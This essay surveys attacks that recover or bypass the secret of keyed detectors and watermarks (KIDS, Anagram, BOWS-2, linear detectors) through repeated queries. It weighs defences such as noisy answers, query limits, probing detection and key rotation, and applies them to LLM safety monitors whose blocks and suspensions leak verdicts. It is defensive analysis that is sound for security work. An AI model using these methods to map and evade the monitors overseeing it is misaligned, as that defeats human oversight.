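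An anomaly detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when a message differs too much from it. Attackers who know the model of normal traffic can disguise an attack, for example by padding it with harmless text until the whole message looks normal. To prevent this, Mrdovic and Drazenovic proposed KIDS in 2010, a detector whose model of normal traffic depends on a secret key.

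KIDS cuts each message into "words" at certain byte values and learns which words are normal. The key is the set of byte values where it cuts. For example, if the detector cuts "id=42&name=li" at "=" and "&", it gets "id", "42", "name" and "li". If it cuts at "4" and "a", it gets "id=", "2&n" and "me=li". An attacker who doesn't know where the detector cuts can't tell which padding would look normal.

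The key in KIDS is a subset of the 256 possible byte values, so there are up to 2^256 keys. But in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) found that recovering the key is "extremely simple" for an attacker who can send messages and get feedback. They described one attack that uses the anomaly score and another that uses only whether the detector raised an alarm. Both needed only a small number of queries, and they concluded that KIDS lacks the security its designers had claimed.

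The number of keys is misleading because the attacker can learn about each byte value separately, which a good cipher never allows. If one clean answer showed whether a given value is in the key, 256 answers would reveal the whole key.

Anagram, another intrusion detector, uses a secret mask to divide each message into parts, which it scores separately. According to *Randomized anagram revisited*, an attacker who could send inputs of their choice recovered the mask after a short interaction. An attacker who knew the mask could evade Anagram more easily than if it had used no mask at all. One likely reason is that the attacker could spread suspicious content over several parts so that no part looked unusual.

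The keys did make some difference. In *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks*, Pastrana Portillo (2014) also attacked four detectors that used standard classifiers and no key, and needed no queries to evade them. He trained a simple model on similar traffic, looked for the features it relied on, and evaded all four detectors by changing the case of one letter in an attack. A secret key blocks this kind of preparation, so the attacker has to interact with the real detector. Pastrana Portillo complains that designers usually stop their security analysis at that point and almost never consider an attacker who first recovers the secret and then evades the detector.

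### Why the work grows with the number of dimensions

Designers of image watermarks faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they expected to put detectors into consumer devices. Cox and Linnartz described an attack of this kind in 1997. In *Watermark estimation through detector analysis* (1998), Kalker, Linnartz and Van Dijk asked whether the public could deduce the secret from a detector they could use but not open, and how much work it would take. The method became known as sensitivity analysis because the attacker studies how small changes to the input affect the verdict.

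Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, calculated that each yes-or-no answer from a detector reveals at most one bit about the watermark. An attacker therefore needs at least 128 answers to identify a random 128-bit key. Attackers can get fairly near this minimum with many watermark detectors, but not with a cipher, where testing a wrong key rules out only that key.

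Take a linear detector, which multiplies each number in the input by a secret number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

flag x if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > τ

Suppose the attacker has an input whose score is almost exactly τ. Raising x₁ slightly pushes the score above τ if w₁ is positive and below it if w₁ is negative, so one answer reveals the sign of w₁. To learn the size of w₁, the attacker can measure how far x₁ has to move before the verdict changes. Each further answer halves the range of possible values, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

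The detector has n unknown numbers, and the attacker can measure them one at a time. The work therefore grows in proportion to n, while the number of possible keys grows exponentially. El Choubassi and Moulin, in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, give the total as K × L detector answers, for L measurements with K search steps each. More search steps help only until limited numerical precision and other noise hide finer detail. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) describes a version for spread-spectrum watermarks that takes a single pass of at most n + 1 steps.

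An attacker who needs only a rough estimate can stop much earlier. The table shows what an ideal attacker could learn about a random key direction with 3,584 dimensions, the size used in the AWM tests, if the attacker could set each input number freely:

| Answers | What the attacker learns | Cosine with the key direction |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | The signs of a quarter of the numbers | 0.40 |
| 3,584 | The sign of every number | 0.80 |
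| 35,840 | Every number, to about a thousandth of its range | Almost 1 |

A cosine of 0.4 between the attacker's estimate and the key was enough to remove a spread-spectrum watermark. The simple method reached this with 900 detector answers, while blind guessing would take more than 2^450 attempts. Each answer carries at most one bit, so any attack needs at least about 450 answers. The simple method therefore uses at most about twice as many as the best possible method.

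These counts don't apply directly to AWM, whose threat model excludes detector queries. Someone who writes prompts can only choose words, and each choice changes thousands of the numbers in a hidden state at once. The LLM also varies its responses at random. Both would increase the number of queries needed, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The direction is no harder to describe than in the linear example, so the length of AWM's seed would not be the main obstacle.

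### Attacks that never estimate the key

A curved or irregular decision boundary makes the calculation harder, because one set of secret numbers no longer describes the whole boundary. *Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018) describes an older method, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, that doesn't require knowing the detector's formula. It works out the boundary's slope and curvature near one image from small changes in the verdict. The attacker then knows how to move that image across the boundary without knowing the boundary's shape elsewhere.

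Quiring and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate a watermark detector and attacked the imitation. They chose the BOWS-2 watermark. Bas and Furon had put its effective key length at 128 bits because of its seed. The training set contained 40,000 small greyscale images, half of them marked with the same key. They assumed that the attacker knows roughly which image frequencies carry the mark and can use the real detector to collect examples and check results.

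The attack removed the watermark from all 250 test images. It typically changed pixels by roughly three brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255, and random noise of similar size removed the watermark from far fewer images. Attacks that specialists had designed by hand for this watermark damaged the images less, but the neural network could be used without anyone studying the scheme first. The attack never estimated the key, so the key's 128 bits gave no protection against it.

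In 2023 Jiang, Zhang and Gong applied the same general idea to watermarks in AI-generated images. One of their attacks uses only a detector's yes-or-no answers. It starts with a version of the image so degraded that the detector no longer finds the mark, then searches for a version closer to the original in which the detector still finds no mark. Gesny and Giboulot pointed out that most neural watermarks for images have no key, but adding one wouldn't necessarily stop this search, because the attacker only has to find one good image that the detector classifies as unmarked and doesn't need to know the key to do so.

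An attack like this has to start again for every image, whereas an attacker who has estimated the key can remove the mark from any number of items without further queries, and can also forge it. A key that resists estimation therefore still has some value, because it forces the attacker to make new queries for each image and makes forgery harder.

### Making each answer less informative

A defender can reduce what attackers learn by sometimes giving a wrong answer. Information theory sets a limit on how much a noisy answer can carry. If the detector flips its verdict at random with probability q, each answer carries at most

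1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. The table shows what this means for an attacker who could otherwise get a full bit from every answer:

| Share of wrong answers | Bits per answer, at most | Increase in queries, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 times |

Uniform noise is therefore a poor defence, because a detector that is wrong a quarter of the time is nearly useless to honest users, while the attacker only needs to send about five times as many queries.

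Adding noise only near the threshold makes more sense, because attackers get their most useful answers there and few ordinary items fall there. Linnartz and van Dijk proposed a method that they say reduces the leakage by orders of magnitude. If it reduced the leakage a thousandfold, an attacker would need 900,000 answers instead of the 900 in the earlier example. Collecting them with a DVD player would take years, but a program that gets ten answers a second from an online detector would finish in 25 hours.

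Quiring and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that the share of positive answers still changes gradually across the noisy region. An attacker can send many slightly different queries and look for the points where, say, half of the answers are positive. Those points form a new boundary, which the attacker can study in place of the hidden one. The same attack works if the defender combines several detectors that each look at a random selection of pixels.

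A designer can also change the scoring formula so that each measurement reveals less. El Choubassi and Moulin treat this as a game in which the designer publishes a formula and the attacker responds with the best test signals. They measure the attacker's gain by Fisher information, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate the secret. If each measurement provides information J, an estimate of one secret number after ρ measurements has a variance of at least about 1/(ρJ).

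In their example with image data, the most reliable detector gave the attacker a J of about 3,183. A slightly mismatched formula reduced J to about 1,204. A more mismatched one reduced it to about 412, so the attacker would need nearly eight times as many measurements for the same precision as with the most reliable detector. The detector became only slightly less reliable. For a signal of 1,000 numbers, the upper limit on its error rate rose from 0.09% to 0.14%.

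This is a much better trade-off than uniform noise, and a designer who expects queries has little reason not to use it. But the attacker's work still grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. An eightfold increase matters if each query takes a person a minute, but hardly matters if a program can send thousands an hour.

### Limiting queries and looking for probing

A provider that runs the detector on its own computers can also limit how often people use it. If each account gets 100 answers a day, an attacker who needs 35,840 answers would take almost a year with one account, but less than four days with 100. The rough estimate from 900 answers would take only nine queries from each of the 100 accounts. A query limit is therefore only as effective as the checks that stop one person from opening many accounts, and both the limit and the checks inconvenience honest users. Journalists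 who want to check a large collection of pictures, for example, would reach the limit much sooner than an attacker who spreads queries over many days.

Delaying the answers slows attacks in which each query depends on the last result. If the provider releases verdicts once a week, a search with ten successive steps takes ten weeks. The attacker can avoid much of the delay by sending independent queries at the same time. Once the attacker has an input close to the threshold, the queries about individual signs don't depend on one another, so all 900 could go out in the same week. Delay is also a drawback for a safety monitor, because someone getting harmful help can continue until the provider acts.

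A defender can also look for the attack itself. Attackers who search for a boundary tend to send long series of similar inputs, many of them close to the threshold. Quiring and colleagues describe a second detector that compares each query with earlier ones and blocks access or gives misleading answers if it finds such a series. Watermark researchers had used this idea for years, and Quiring and colleagues showed that it could also hinder attempts to copy a machine-learning model from its answers.

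Another defence, borrowed from machine learning, is to have the detector give correct answers only for plausible images. Attackers often test a detector with distorted images that no ordinary user would submit, since a test image doesn't have to look good. This defence forces them to use realistic images instead, but honest users with unusual pictures may also get unreliable answers.

Later systems applied the search for suspicious series of queries to image classifiers. Blacklight, one of the best known, stopped every attack in a wide range, even when the attackers slightly altered their queries to hide the similarity. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) confirmed that result for existing attacks but concluded that such defences are not yet secure. The earlier attackers had made only simple changes to their queries, so their failure was little evidence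 that the defence would stop attackers who adapt more thoroughly.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) looks at how each query differs from the previous one. An attacker who estimates a gradient repeatedly adds random changes, which produces a different pattern from ordinary use. The paper reports fewer missed attacks and fewer false alarms than with existing defences, but those results come from the method's designers. Blacklight's history is a reason to wait for attacks built specifically against the new method before relying on them.

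Such defences require the provider to store users' past queries, or a compressed record of them, which creates a privacy risk. The provider also has to compare each new query with those records, and may mistake someone who edits the same photograph twenty times for an attacker. Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, so the comparison has to cover all users. These defences don't help against people who prepare an attack on a surrogate and send only the final version.

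Replacing the key makes everything the attacker has learned about it out of date. If an attacker needs 35,840 answers and can get 1,000 a day, the provider would have to change the key at least every five weeks. If 900 answers are enough, it would have to do so every day. The provider doesn't know which of these attackers it faces, or how many queries came from the same person. Each new key also requires KIDS to relearn its model of normal traffic, and AWM to retrain the LLM. Changing the key does nothing against searches like the one by Jiang and colleagues if the attacker finishes with an item before the change.

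| Defence | What it does to the attacker | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No answers | Leaves only attacks without feedback | The provider can't visibly act on alarms |
| Noisy answers | Multiplies the number of queries | Wrong verdicts for honest users |
| Delayed answers | Slows searches with many successive steps | Harmful use continues in the meantime |
| Query limits | Forces the attacker to open more accounts | Restrictions and identity checks for everyone |
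| Detection of probing | Exposes series of similar queries | Stored queries and false accusations |
| Key replacement | Discards what the attacker has learned | Retraining and testing |

Only the absence of answers removes the leak, and a provider would find it hard to achieve.

### When a provider's actions become answers

A provider's actions can reveal a monitor's verdicts even if the provider never publishes them. If the provider replaces a harmful response with an error message, the user learns that the monitor flagged that response. A suspended account is less informative, because the user may not know which of many conversations caused it. Warnings, requests for identification, a sudden switch to a weaker model and unusually slow responses can also give information about the verdicts, as can a lack of action if the provider normally acts within a known time.

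A provider's action reveals more when a user can more easily link it to a particular verdict. Suppose a provider reviews accounts once a week and suspends any account with at least three responses that raised alarms. A suspended user who sent 50 prompts that week learns that at least three of the responses raised alarms, but not which ones. If the provider also considers payment records and reports from other companies, the user can't be sure that the monitor led to the suspension. Each of these steps makes the detector's verdicts harder to infer, but also makes it easier for a harmful user to carry on unnoticed.

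Suspension also means that an attacker loses accounts to get answers. In the example with 900 answers, about half of the questions would raise an alarm, so the attacker would lose around 450 accounts if every alarm led to a suspension. But the provider can't assume that it gives away only one bit for each account it closes, because the attacker also learns from queries that don't raise an alarm, and loses no accounts for them. If only one query in a hundred raises an alarm, each answer carries about 0.08 bits, but the attacker gets about eight bits per lost account, compared with two when half of the queries raise an alarm.

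LLMs often refuse harmful requests without any monitor, so if a blocked response looks exactly like an ordinary refusal, the user can't easily tell whether the model or the monitor stopped it. The wording, the timing or a response that breaks off halfway could still reveal which one did. A provider that wants this protection has to make the two kinds of refusal look the same to users, so an honest user also wouldn't know when the monitor had made a mistake.

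That conflicts with a fair appeals process. If the provider tells users exactly which response raised the alarm, it gives them a precise answer, and a ruling on the appeal adds more. To limit this, the provider could have a person judge the appeal by reading the conversation, and report only whether the conversation broke a published policy. The user would then learn mostly about the policy rather than the key, although a successful appeal would still identify a false alarm.

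How much a detector has to reveal depends on what it is for. A public service that tells people whether a picture is AI-generated can make its answers slower, rarer or less precise, but it can't withhold them. The provider of a private monitor can collect alarms for later review, but this stops less harm as it happens. Blocking responses in real time stops the most harm but also gives attackers the quickest feedback. A provider that blocks responses should therefore test its detector against attackers who can see every block, since results from no-box attackers, such as those in the AWM study, don't cover that case.
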